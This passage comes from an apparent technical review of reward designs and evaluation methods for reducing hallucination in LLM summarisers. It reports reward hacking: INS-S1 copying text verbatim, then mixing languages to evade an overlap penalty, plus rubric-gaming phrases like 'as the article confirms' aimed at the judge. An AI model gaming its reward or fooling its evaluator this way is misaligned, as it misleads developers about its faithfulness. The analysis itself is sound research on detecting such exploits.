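$$r_{\text{veto}}(x,y)=v(x,y)\sum_{k} w_k\,s(c_k,x,y).$$

The value of $v$ is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported claims and 0 if it finds any, so no amount of coverage can make up for an unsupported claim that the judge detects.

A veto, which gives every failing summary a score of zero, weakens the training signal. GRPO compares summaries within a group, so a group in which every summary fails provides no signal. When only 5% of a model's summaries pass, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no passing summary, and the model learns nothing from them about faithfulness or coverage. A veto therefore suits a summariser that is already fairly faithful.

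The veto also magnifies the judge's false alarms. Suppose every claim in a summary is supported and covers one key fact, but the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each claim. A summary with $n$ claims then earns $n \times 0.9^n$ points on average. The tenth claim adds nothing to this average and the eleventh lowers it, so the summariser learns to leave out true facts. A developer can reduce this effect by having a second judge confirm an error before the veto applies, though the veto will then miss some real errors.

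### INS-S1 and the four versions of its reward

*An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained INS-S1, a family of insurance models built on Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers used Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) as a reward. This fact-checker assesses whether a source document fully entails a summary. Roit and colleagues had used an entailment model similarly, and their summariser copied only a little more from the source as a result. INS-S1, however, copied outright, and the researchers revised the reward three times.

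| Version | What the researchers added | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reward based on HHEM scores | Copied text from the prompt verbatim |
| 2 | A penalty for sharing too many word sequences with the prompt | Mixed Chinese and English, which avoided the overlap check |
| 3 | A requirement to keep to one language | Repeated the same structural patterns |
| 4 | A penalty for repetitive patterns | – |

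The second version shows why a copying penalty is hard to get right. An overlap check compares strings of words, so a model can evade it by translating one word in each string and copying the rest. Each new penalty stopped the behaviour the researchers had just observed, but they then had to discover the next one. Sun and colleagues had handled self-praise in SALMON similarly, by adding a rule after they noticed it.

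The original Qwen3-32B had a measured hallucination rate of 2.8%, compared with 0.6% for INS-S1-32B. Scores on six general tests of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and knowledge changed by less than two points. But HHEM supplied both the reward and the hallucination rates, so the true rate may be higher than 0.6% if training led the model to make errors that HHEM misses. Roit and colleagues found a large gap of this kind between their entailment scores and human ratings. Zhu and colleagues give no hallucination rate for the intermediate versions and no measure of copying for the final one, so readers can't tell how each penalty affected hallucination or how much copying remained.

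The two models differed in their supervised training as well as their reward. Before reinforcement learning, INS-S1 had supervised training on summarisation, finding evidence among distractors, checking its own answers and refusing to answer when the evidence was missing. In a separate test on the smaller Qwen3-14B, supervised training alone, on this kind of data and on insurance questions, raised a factuality score from 74.8 to 88.4.

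A double-blind comparison on real customer queries provides a partial check on the HHEM result. It compared a larger version, INS-S1-235B, with Qwen3-235B after both had received further training for the company's insurance assistant. INS-S1's factuality rate was 92.5%, against 89.6% for Qwen3, so its share of failed answers was a little over a quarter lower. The HHEM rate had fallen by nearly four fifths. Because the model and task were different, and the answers were not summaries, this gap is only weak evidence that HHEM overstates the improvement.

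### A reward that counts names

A narrower checker looks only at named entities, such as people, organisations and places. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, rewarded Flan-T5-Large, a Google model, for the names it used in summaries of meeting transcripts. Software extracts the names, so the method needs no human judgments of factuality. The reward, called EHI, combines five factors:

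$$\text{EHI}=\frac{e^{PH}+e^{EF}}{e^{PH}+e^{EF}+e^{NH}+e^{OF}+e^{LF}}.$$

The first two factors are meant to capture good behaviour: adding correct, helpful names ($PH$) and taking names accurately from the source ($EF$). The other three are meant to capture faults: including ungrounded names ($NH$), focusing too much on a few names ($OF$) and omitting important ones ($LF$). A higher index is supposed to mean a more faithful summary, despite the index's name.

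Katwe and colleagues report that the Entity Hallucination Index ranged from 0 to about 0.55 before training and from 0.3 to 0.6 afterwards. In their example, the original summary described a deal between IBM and Oracle, although the transcript did not mention IBM. The trained model's summary named Oracle and Microsoft, and scored 0.52, compared with 0.12 for the original. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Entity Hallucination Index for Text Summarization* (2026), a later publication of the method, also reports that it improves entity faithfulness and accuracy on meeting transcripts.

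Katwe and colleagues state that the index reaches 1 when all three faults are zero, but $e^0$ is 1, so the faults still add 3 to the denominator. If every factor lies between 0 and 1, the index can only range from about 0.20 to 0.64, so the reported 0.12 is impossible. After training, the index used as the reward also had a strong inverse correlation with a separate measure of how well a summary's names matched those in the reference summary.

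The definitions of the factors may be a bigger problem. *CHI* (2026), which builds a broader index on this one, gives an exact formula for each factor. Its $PH$ measures overlap with the names in the reference summary, whether or not they are in the source. $OF$ measures overlap with the names in the source and counts as a fault. Suppose a shortened library story contains only two names, "Mill Road" and "March" (counting the month as a name), and its reference summary mentions Mill Road and a Councillor Patel who is not in the story.

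| Names in the summary | Index |
|---|---|
| Mill Road | 0.435 |
| Mill Road and Patel (reference only) | 0.504 |
| Mill Road and Leeds (in neither text) | 0.400 |
| Mill Road and March (source only) | 0.381 |

Adding the unsupported councillor raises the index, and adding the supported date lowers it more than adding an invented city does. Katwe and colleagues describe the factors only in words, so they may have calculated them differently. But a summariser trained on the formulas in *CHI* would learn to imitate the references, including their invented details. No version of the index would penalise "to save money", because it contains no name.

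The team also entered a shared competition on meeting minutes, which provided an outside test. In *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge*, Shinde, Besacier and colleagues (2025) evaluated the entries automatically because they lacked funding for human raters. On project meetings, the minutes from the team's four models averaged between 36 and 78 words, compared with 429 for human-written minutes and 388 for GPT-4's. Such short minutes must omit a great deal, but the comparison doesn't show whether the reward shortened them or the small models would have written as little without it.

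### Why usefulness is not enough

A developer can reward a summary for what a reader can do with it, instead of listing criteria. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *MaxIM* for summaries that a model updates as new text arrives, for example after each section of a paper or each turn of a conversation. The old text then becomes unavailable, and another model has to work from the summary. One of their rewards measures how much the summary helps a separate model, the critic, predict a target, such as the answers to later questions or what the user wants.

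Jeong and colleagues argue that this reward alone doesn't prevent a summariser from inventing content. Many different summaries can predict the same target equally well, and the reward doesn't depend on whether their content came from the source. Suppose the reward measures how well a summary of the library story predicts a later article reporting that the council cut its spending. Adding "to save money" to the summary improves the prediction and raises the reward, even though the story gives no motive.

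Their remedy is a second reward for consistency with the source. For a summary $z$ with words $z_1,\dots,z_{|z|}$, it is

$$r_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{i=1}^{|z|}\Big[\log q(z_i\mid z_{<i},h)-\log q(z_i\mid z_{<i})\Big],$$

where $h$ is the previous summary together with the new text, and $q$ is the probability that the critic gives to each word. The first term is high when the word is likely given the source. The second replaces the source with a placeholder and shows how likely the word would have been anyway. If "March" has a probability of 0.50 with the library story and 0.05 without it, it contributes 2.30. If "to save money" has a probability of 0.10 with the story and 0.20 without it, the phrase contributes −0.69. Both terms include the summary's earlier words, so the general tendency of closure stories to mention money largely cancels out.

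Jeong and colleagues considered the reverse calculation, which measures how well the summary predicts the source. They rejected it because an invented sentence added to a good summary need not make the source harder to predict. But their own version averages over all the words, so a short invention in a long summary barely changes the score.

They trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep notes on a user's goals and preferences during conversations, and to summarise scientific papers in at most 500 tokens. GPT-4.1 then split the final summaries into atomic claims and compared them with the source. The experiments combined the two rewards with a third for accuracy on the task. In the table, "false" means that GPT-4.1 classified a claim as fabricated or distorted.

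| Rewards used in training | False claims, conversations (%) | Supported claims per summary, conversations | False claims, papers (%) | Supported claims per summary, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.04 | 18.7 | 0.50 | 33.0 |
| Task | 7.04 | 23.1 | 0.65 | 47.3 |
| Task and prediction | 6.48 | 22.0 | 0.56 | 49.9 |
| Prediction and consistency | 10.53 | 20.5 | 0.78 | 63.4 |
| All three | 4.27 | 40.3 | 1.06 | 54.0 |

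In summaries of conversations, adding the consistency reward to the other two lowered the share of false claims from 6.48% to 4.27%, as the argument predicts. But the summaries also made many more claims, so the number of false claims per summary rose slightly, from roughly 1.6 to 1.9 (estimated by dividing the averages). In summaries of papers, the share of false claims rose from 0.56% to 1.06%. Invented claims were already rare there, which left little for the consistency reward to remove.

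In the fourth row, where training used the prediction and consistency rewards but no reward for the task, 10.53% of the claims in conversations were false, almost as many as without training. The consistency reward evidently helped only when combined with a reward for getting the task right.

The results support the warning about usefulness. Five turns into a conversation, GPT-4.1 rated the notes of the model trained only on the task as more useful than the untrained model's in 82.1% of comparisons, compared with 79.5% for the model trained on all three rewards. For truthfulness, the figures were 70.5% and 78.6%, respectively. Jeong and colleagues attribute the difference to guesses about the user, which a judge rating such notes for helpfulness will reward.

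The prediction reward also discourages vague summaries, because they help the critic predict very little. For summaries of papers, a separate model answered multiple-choice questions from the summary alone. It received one point for a correct answer, zero for declining and minus a third of a point for a wrong answer, so blind guessing among four options scored zero on average. Training on all three rewards gave a score of 66.4%, compared with 54.4% for the task reward alone.

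### Penalties with a bonus for completeness

The clearest evidence that a rubric reward can reduce hallucination comes from outside document summarisation. *KuaFu* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese internet company Tencent that summarises people's interests and answers questions about long records of what they clicked, viewed and read. To save computation, the system compresses each item in the record into a few vectors. The model that writes the answer receives only these vectors, and it often invents plausible details to fill the gaps.

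During reinforcement learning, a judge compared each answer with the original text of the record. The reward was

$$r(y)=b(\text{comp}(y))-\sum_{c=1}^{4}w_c\,\mathbb{1}[y\text{ contains error }c].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answer $y$ contains that type of error and 0 otherwise. The bonus $b$ depends on whether the answer is complete, partial or missing. Its purpose is to stop the model from avoiding errors by withholding information. Hui and colleagues set the weights by the harm that each error does to the user:

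- Fabrication, such as an invented name, number or event, costs 0.45.
- A wrong date costs 0.24.
- A factual distortion or faulty inference costs 0.24.
- Wrongly reporting that the record contains nothing relevant costs 0.07.

This is a weighted sum without a veto, so a fabricated detail can raise the total reward, but only if the added completeness raises the bonus by more than 0.45. Depending on the definitions, the invented library motive could count as a fabrication or as a faulty inference, which carries about half the penalty. It could also go unpenalised, because the judge is instructed to be lenient about mild inferences.

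GPT-5.5, a stronger model than the one that supplied the reward, assessed 1,000 answers before and after this training. The share containing a fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share that were fully correct rose from 56% to 90%. Human annotators labelled a subset of the test answers, and Claude Opus 4.8 served as a third judge.

| Change after training (percentage points) | Human annotators | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
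|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a fabrication | −28.4 | −29.0 | −27.8 |
| Answers with a wrong date | −8.1 | −8.5 | −8.8 |
| Answers with a distortion or faulty inference | −5.2 | −5.5 | −5.1 |
| Answers that wrongly report nothing relevant | +1.3 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Complete answers | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.9 |

The agreement with human annotators makes this result much stronger than INS-S1's, because the model cannot have improved merely by exploiting the judge that trained it. The increase in omissions was also small. More answers wrongly reported finding nothing, as expected from the low weight on that error, but the share of complete answers did not fall. Hui and colleagues did not test the reward without the completeness bonus, so it is unclear whether the bonus kept that share from falling.

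The improvement may be smaller for ordinary summaries. Initially, a third of the answers contained a fabrication because the model was working from compressed evidence, and all 1,000 questions concerned long records. A summariser that can read the whole article has fewer gaps to fill, so training has fewer easy errors to remove.

### Vague wording and text aimed at the judge

A fact-checker also accepts statements that are too broad to be wrong. "The council made a decision about a library" follows from the library story, so an entailment model would accept it. The entailment reward used by Roit and colleagues in 2023 led their summariser to replace some specific details with broader ones. A rubric can counter this if its items require the specific detail. A summary that says the library will close "soon" would satisfy "Covers the timing of the closure" but not "Gives March as the closing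 date".

Shan and Shao describe a similar change in EvoLM, a system that revises its own rubrics during training. Its early criteria included "Ensure mathematical accuracy", while later ones named the answer, 144, and the figure it came from. The closest evidence for summaries is the FeedSum experiment, where scores based on specific key facts improved both completeness and faithfulness, though it did not measure vagueness directly.

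In their survey, Shan and Shao identify three ways in which models exploit the wording of a rubric. A model can pad its response to look complete, satisfy one criterion at the expense of another, or repeat the rubric's own words, for example by writing "I have ensured safety" without having done anything to ensure it. A summariser could similarly write "as the article confirms" before an invented motive. Shan and Shao present this classification as their synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding, although they consider the broader problem of over-optimising a reward well established.

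They suggest looking for cases where rubric scores and human preferences diverge, checking claims such as "as the article confirms" separately, and scoring the same response with differently worded rubrics. They also propose a measure of whether a criterion's meaning has drifted. A judge scores a fixed set of responses at the start of training and again later, and the drift is

$$\text{drift}=1-\text{corr}(s_t,s_0),$$

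where $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the two sets of scores. If the judge still ranks the responses in the same order, the rank correlation is 1 and the drift is zero. They have not yet tested this measure, and it can detect only changes in the judge. A summariser that learns to write "as the article confirms" does not alter the fixed set, so an unchanged judge would show no drift however often the phrase fooled it. Detecting that requires fresh summaries and a second judge, as in the *KuaFu* tests.

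Preventing such text is harder than detecting it. As a direction for research, Shan and Shao suggest training against several plausible wordings of a rubric at once, so that a phrase that satisfies one wording is less likely to satisfy them all. The closest earlier result is from Constitutional AI, where varying the principle between comparisons made the reward model more robust.

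## How well the reduction can be measured, and where error rates stand in 2026

A developer who tests a trained summariser with a second judge also needs to know how often that judge is wrong. In some tests, unsupported claims are now so rare that the judge's false alarms can outnumber the summariser's errors.

### How the main measures work

MiniCheck, which Hu and colleagues used to score their self-critical summariser, estimates whether a document supports a claim. Its developers had GPT-4 write realistic factual errors through a structured procedure, then trained small models on the results to teach them to check every fact in a claim and combine evidence from several sentences (*MiniCheck*, 2024). In the library story, for example, the vote and the petition are in different sentences. A checker that compared each claim with one sentence at a time would wrongly reject "the council voted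 to close the library despite a 1,200-signature petition".

The best version of the checker, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost. The lower cost matters because reinforcement learning can require checking a million summaries. But GPT-4 produced all the errors in the training data, so the checker may be worse at detecting other kinds.

HHEM gives a whole summary a score between 0 and 1. Vectara, which makes it, counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination, so a summary with one wrong name counts the same as one that is entirely invented. In *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara presents that version as better than GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations, but the company sells the detector and has an interest in the result.

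A developer can have a language model judge each claim, each sentence (as FineSurE does) or the whole summary. Human annotators can also look in the source for support for each claim, but this is slow and they often disagree.

### How far checkers and people agree

Song and colleagues tested FineSurE on FRANK, a collection of 2,246 news summaries in which three annotators had checked each sentence for errors. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58, so their labels are too uncertain for any checker to match perfectly. If two annotators each marked 10% of sentences as unfaithful, a kappa of 0.58 would mean that they gave the same verdict on about 92% of all sentences, but that each confirmed only about 62% of the sentences the other marked.

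FaithBench is a harder test, with 75 articles and ten summaries of each by different language models, all annotated by people for hallucinations. Even the best detectors had accuracies near 50%, partly because the articles were chosen for having summaries that detectors had often disagreed about. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on a summary, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such summaries is 50% however good they are elsewhere. FaithBench therefore measures how detectors perform on difficult cases and can't be used to estimate their accuracy on ordinary ones.

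*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) used a prompting method called FaithJudge to compare language-model judges with the same human annotations. The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.5 |
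| GPT-4o | 79.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 84.0 |
| Majority vote of Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o | 80.7 |

The majority vote of the three judges scored only 1.2 points higher than GPT-4o alone. It would have reached about 86% if the judges had made their mistakes independently, and equally often on good and bad summaries. They evidently tend to be wrong about the same summaries, so a second judge catches fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent.

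A detector can also be very reliable about what it flags and still miss most errors. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, an online table of benchmark results, lists a Vectara detector with 100% precision and 26.9% recall in March 2026. Every answer it flagged contained a hallucination, but it found only about a quarter of the hallucinated answers. Another detector, RT4CHART, found 71.8% of them with 84.5% precision. These tests used answers based on retrieved documents, so the figures may differ for summaries alone.

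When errors are rare, accuracy hides this weakness. If 5% of answers are unfaithful, a judge that accepts everything is 95% accurate. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) took a majority vote of several models on whether answers to questions about a passage were faithful to it, and compared the result with GPT-4o's verdict. The vote was over 93% accurate, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.325. Even unanimous votes that an answer was unfaithful matched GPT-4o's verdict only about half the time.

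Checkers are better at ranking summarisers than at judging single summaries, because some of their errors cancel out when scores are averaged. On FRANK, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.324 with human faithfulness scores for individual summaries, but 0.883 with the human ranking of the nine summarisers. FineSurE's correlations were 0.833 and 0.950. The errors cancel only if they affect all the summarisers about equally, which is unlikely when one of them has been trained on the checker's verdicts.

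### How checker errors hide progress

Suppose a share $t$ of summaries are bad, meaning that they contain an unsupported claim. If the checker catches a share $r$ of the bad summaries and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good ones, the measured rate is

$$m = r\,t + f\,(1-t).$$

A checker that catches 70% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would have a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, close to that of the best judge in the FaithBench comparison. Suppose training reduces the true share of bad summaries from 5% to 2%.

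| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad summaries | 5% | 2% |
| Bad summaries that the checker flags | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Good summaries that the checker flags | 4.75% | 4.9% |
| Measured rate | 8.25% | 6.3% |

The true rate has fallen by 60%, but the measured rate by only 24%. After training, more than three quarters of the flagged summaries are good ones. A perfect summariser would still have a measured rate of 5%.

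The checker's errors also make an improvement harder to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 summaries before training and 1,000 after, a perfect checker would show a fall of about 3.7 standard errors, which is convincing. The imperfect checker would show a fall of about 1.7 standard errors, which misses the usual threshold for significance. With 7,700 summaries before and after, the fall would be clear even with the imperfect checker.

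A developer who knows $r$ and $f$ can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

$$t=\frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

For a measured rate of 6.3%, this gives an estimate of 2%. But if the checker actually flags 4% of good summaries rather than 5%, the estimate should be 3.5%. When bad summaries are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. The developer would have to measure $r$ and $f$ on human-labelled summaries of the same kind, and again after training, because training can change which errors remain.

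False alarms may also depend on a summariser's style. Suppose a checker catches 70% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good paraphrases, but only 1% of good summaries that mostly copy the source. A copying model with 5% bad summaries would then have a measured error rate of 4.45%, lower than the 6.3% for a paraphrasing model with only 2% bad summaries. Comparing a model with ordinary summarisers that copy to the same extent can expose this problem.

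### When the training judge also evaluates

Using the same judge for training and testing can exaggerate progress. Suppose 10% of a model's summaries contain a wrong number, which the judge always catches, and a different 10% contain an invented motive, which it always misses. Training then reduces wrong numbers to 2%, but invented motives rise to 14% because the reward doesn't penalise them. The error rate measured by the judge falls from 10% to 2%, while the true rate falls only from 20% to 16%.

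This probably explains part of the gap between the entailment scores and the human ratings of Roit and colleagues' summaries. Using a second model as judge only partly fixes the problem. The gain in faithfulness from FeedSum training was smaller when measured with GPT-4o than with the original judge. But the small benefit of voting on FaithBench suggests that GPT-4o could miss some of the same errors as the original judge, so even the smaller figure may be too high.

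Human labels provide a better check, as they did for *KuaFu*, particularly if the annotators, unlike UniSumEval's, can't see a model's verdict.

### Claims, sentences and summaries

Hallucination rates also depend on whether researchers count unsupported claims or summaries that contain at least one. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The expected rate per claim is then 1% however long the summary is, but the chance that a summary contains at least one unsupported claim is 4.9% with five claims and 18.2% with 20.

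Some published results also look more serious when errors are counted per summary instead of per claim. In Jeong and colleagues' tests on scientific papers, training on all three rewards roughly doubled the share of false claims, to 1.06%, and raised the number of claims per summary from about 33 to about 55. If errors were independent, the share of summaries with at least one false claim would have risen from roughly 15% to 44%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably lower, but they would still be much higher than the per-claim rates.

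Counting claims doesn't give a standard unit either, because judges divide the same text differently. When Alotaibi and colleagues had models extract claims from Arabic articles, GPT-4o averaged 22.4 claims per article and Gemma 27B averaged 14.0. The researchers then had each model judge what share of the claims the summaries preserved. The average was 14% with GPT-4o as the judge and 80% with ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic. Most of that difference must come from the judges, because both assessed summaries by the same models.

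Refusals also distort the error rate, because a model can lower it by refusing hard articles without writing any better. Suppose a model summarises 100 articles and ten of the summaries are bad. If it had refused the five hardest articles, four of which led to bad summaries, its error rate would have been 6.3% (6 of 95) instead of 10%.

### Rates for recent models

Vectara's public leaderboard excludes refusals from its hallucination rate but reports how many articles each model summarised. The company relaunched the leaderboard in late 2025 with over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, on subjects such as law, medicine, sport and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens. Every model receives the same prompt, which includes a written faithfulness principle. The model must use only the passage and follow the instruction "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The summary must also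 be no longer than 20% of the original.

By August 2025, leading models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.3% on the older, easier version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. On the new articles, the lowest rate was 3.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Rates were higher because Vectara had chosen harder material, since the leading models' scores had become too close to tell them apart.

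Rates were higher for longer articles and for technical ones. The 20% limit may explain part of the effect of length, because a longer article allows a longer summary, with more opportunities for error. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length but does not adjust the hallucination rate for it.

Google's FACTS Grounding covers a wider range of tasks. Models write detailed responses based on a supplied document, and language-model judges check whether the document supports each response. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a second version of the test with new judges and reported the accuracy of several models in December 2025.

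| Model | Summaries flagged on Vectara's new test (%) | Accuracy on FACTS Grounding, version 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | Over 10 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6 | 69.0 |
| Grok 4 | Over 10 | 54.7 |
| o3 | – | 36.2 |

Lower figures are better in the Vectara column, while higher figures are better in the Google column. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led Google's FACTS Grounding test with 76.2%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Developers have since released newer models, which none of these figures cover.

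A new version of a benchmark can change scores more than a new model does. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a score of 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first version of the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the second version. The preview and the final model may differ slightly, but much of the drop probably came from the change in the benchmark.

The results for Google's own models also show that a model can become more accurate about the world while becoming worse at keeping to a document, which a summariser needs to do. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on questions answered from memory and by 20 points on questions that required a web search. It scored five points lower on grounding, a difference larger than the margins of error.

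### Whether reasoning models do worse

Vectara drew attention to the high hallucination rates of models that reason at length before answering. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B all exceeded 10%, while several models not known for reasoning had much lower rates. DeepSeek's V3.2 model was among the most faithful and its R1 reasoning model was not, but the two differ in more than their use of reasoning, since V3.2 is also newer.

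One possible explanation is that reasoning encourages a model to draw conclusions, which Vectara's prompt forbids. For example, a model that thinks about why a council would close a library may be more likely to mention money. Another possible explanation is that these models write longer summaries. Testing either would require comparing summaries of equal length from the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

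The FACTS results don't suggest a simple penalty for reasoning. All five models with scores in the table can reason before answering, and their accuracy ranges from 36.2% to 74.2%. In the FaithBench comparison, o3-mini was also the best judge of other models' summaries. Reasoning may therefore help a model check summaries even if it turns out to make the model worse at writing them.

### Whether principle-based training explains any of these rates

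The leaderboards can't isolate the effect of training against written principles, because they compare finished models that differ in size, data and many stages of training. Vectara also gives every model the same written principle in the prompt. To attribute a reduction in hallucination to the training, researchers would have to compare two versions of one model that differ only in the principle-based stage.

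INS-S1 comes closest to a leaderboard result of this kind, but HHEM provided both its training reward and its test score, and its supervised training also changed. Seethakantha and colleagues' clinical study isolates the effect of preference training much better, and clinicians found fewer hallucinations after that training. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of the written guidelines, because the best preference pairs came from the detector that matched medical terms.

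### Whether a length limit helps

If longer summaries contain more errors, asking for shorter ones could reduce the error rate. Alotaibi and colleagues tested this on 100 Arabic articles. Six models summarised the articles without a length limit, and five of the six did so again with a 50-word limit. Five judges rated each summary as accurate, inaccurate or not a summary. The average share that failed was 7.20% without the limit and 5.04% with it, which the researchers describe as a 30% reduction in unfaithfulness without retraining.

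The results from the separate judges tell a different story. The table includes only the five models that wrote summaries under both conditions.

| Judge | Failed without a limit (%) | Failed with a 50-word limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 13.4 | 2.2 |
| ALLaM | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Jais 70B | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| All five | 7.28 | 5.04 |
| All except Llama 70B | 5.75 | 5.75 |

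Almost all of the improvement comes from one judge, Llama. Without it, the average is identical under both conditions. Llama may have been the only judge to detect a real improvement, or it may just have scored long summaries more strictly. The study doesn't show which, because nobody labelled the summaries systematically. One researcher informally checked about 100 outputs.

The researchers report that the overall difference is statistically significant, but their test wrongly treats every verdict as independent. Each summary received five verdicts, and the two conditions used the same articles. The choice of judge affected the rejection rate far more than the limit did. GPT-4o rejected less than 1% of the summaries written without a limit, while Jais rejected nearly 18%.

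Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledge that shorter summaries have fewer chances of error, but argue that this can't be the whole explanation because Jais became less faithful under the limit. The figures they cite, 15.67% and 18.2%, are the shares of summaries that Jais rejected as a judge. The first includes Jais's own summaries, but the second covers only other models' because Jais wrote none under the limit. They also cite ALLaM's completeness score of 0.798 as evidence that short summaries can keep the essential facts. That is the average score ALLaM gave as a judge, while its own summaries averaged 0.465 across the judges.

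The share of summaries containing an error can fall simply because the summaries get shorter. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, cutting a summary from ten claims to five reduces the chance of at least one error from 9.6% to 4.9%, even though the individual claims are no more reliable. Readers may still prefer the shorter summary. To find out whether a length limit makes a model's claims more reliable, researchers would need to compare the share of unsupported claims at both lengths and count the key facts the shorter summaries leave out.
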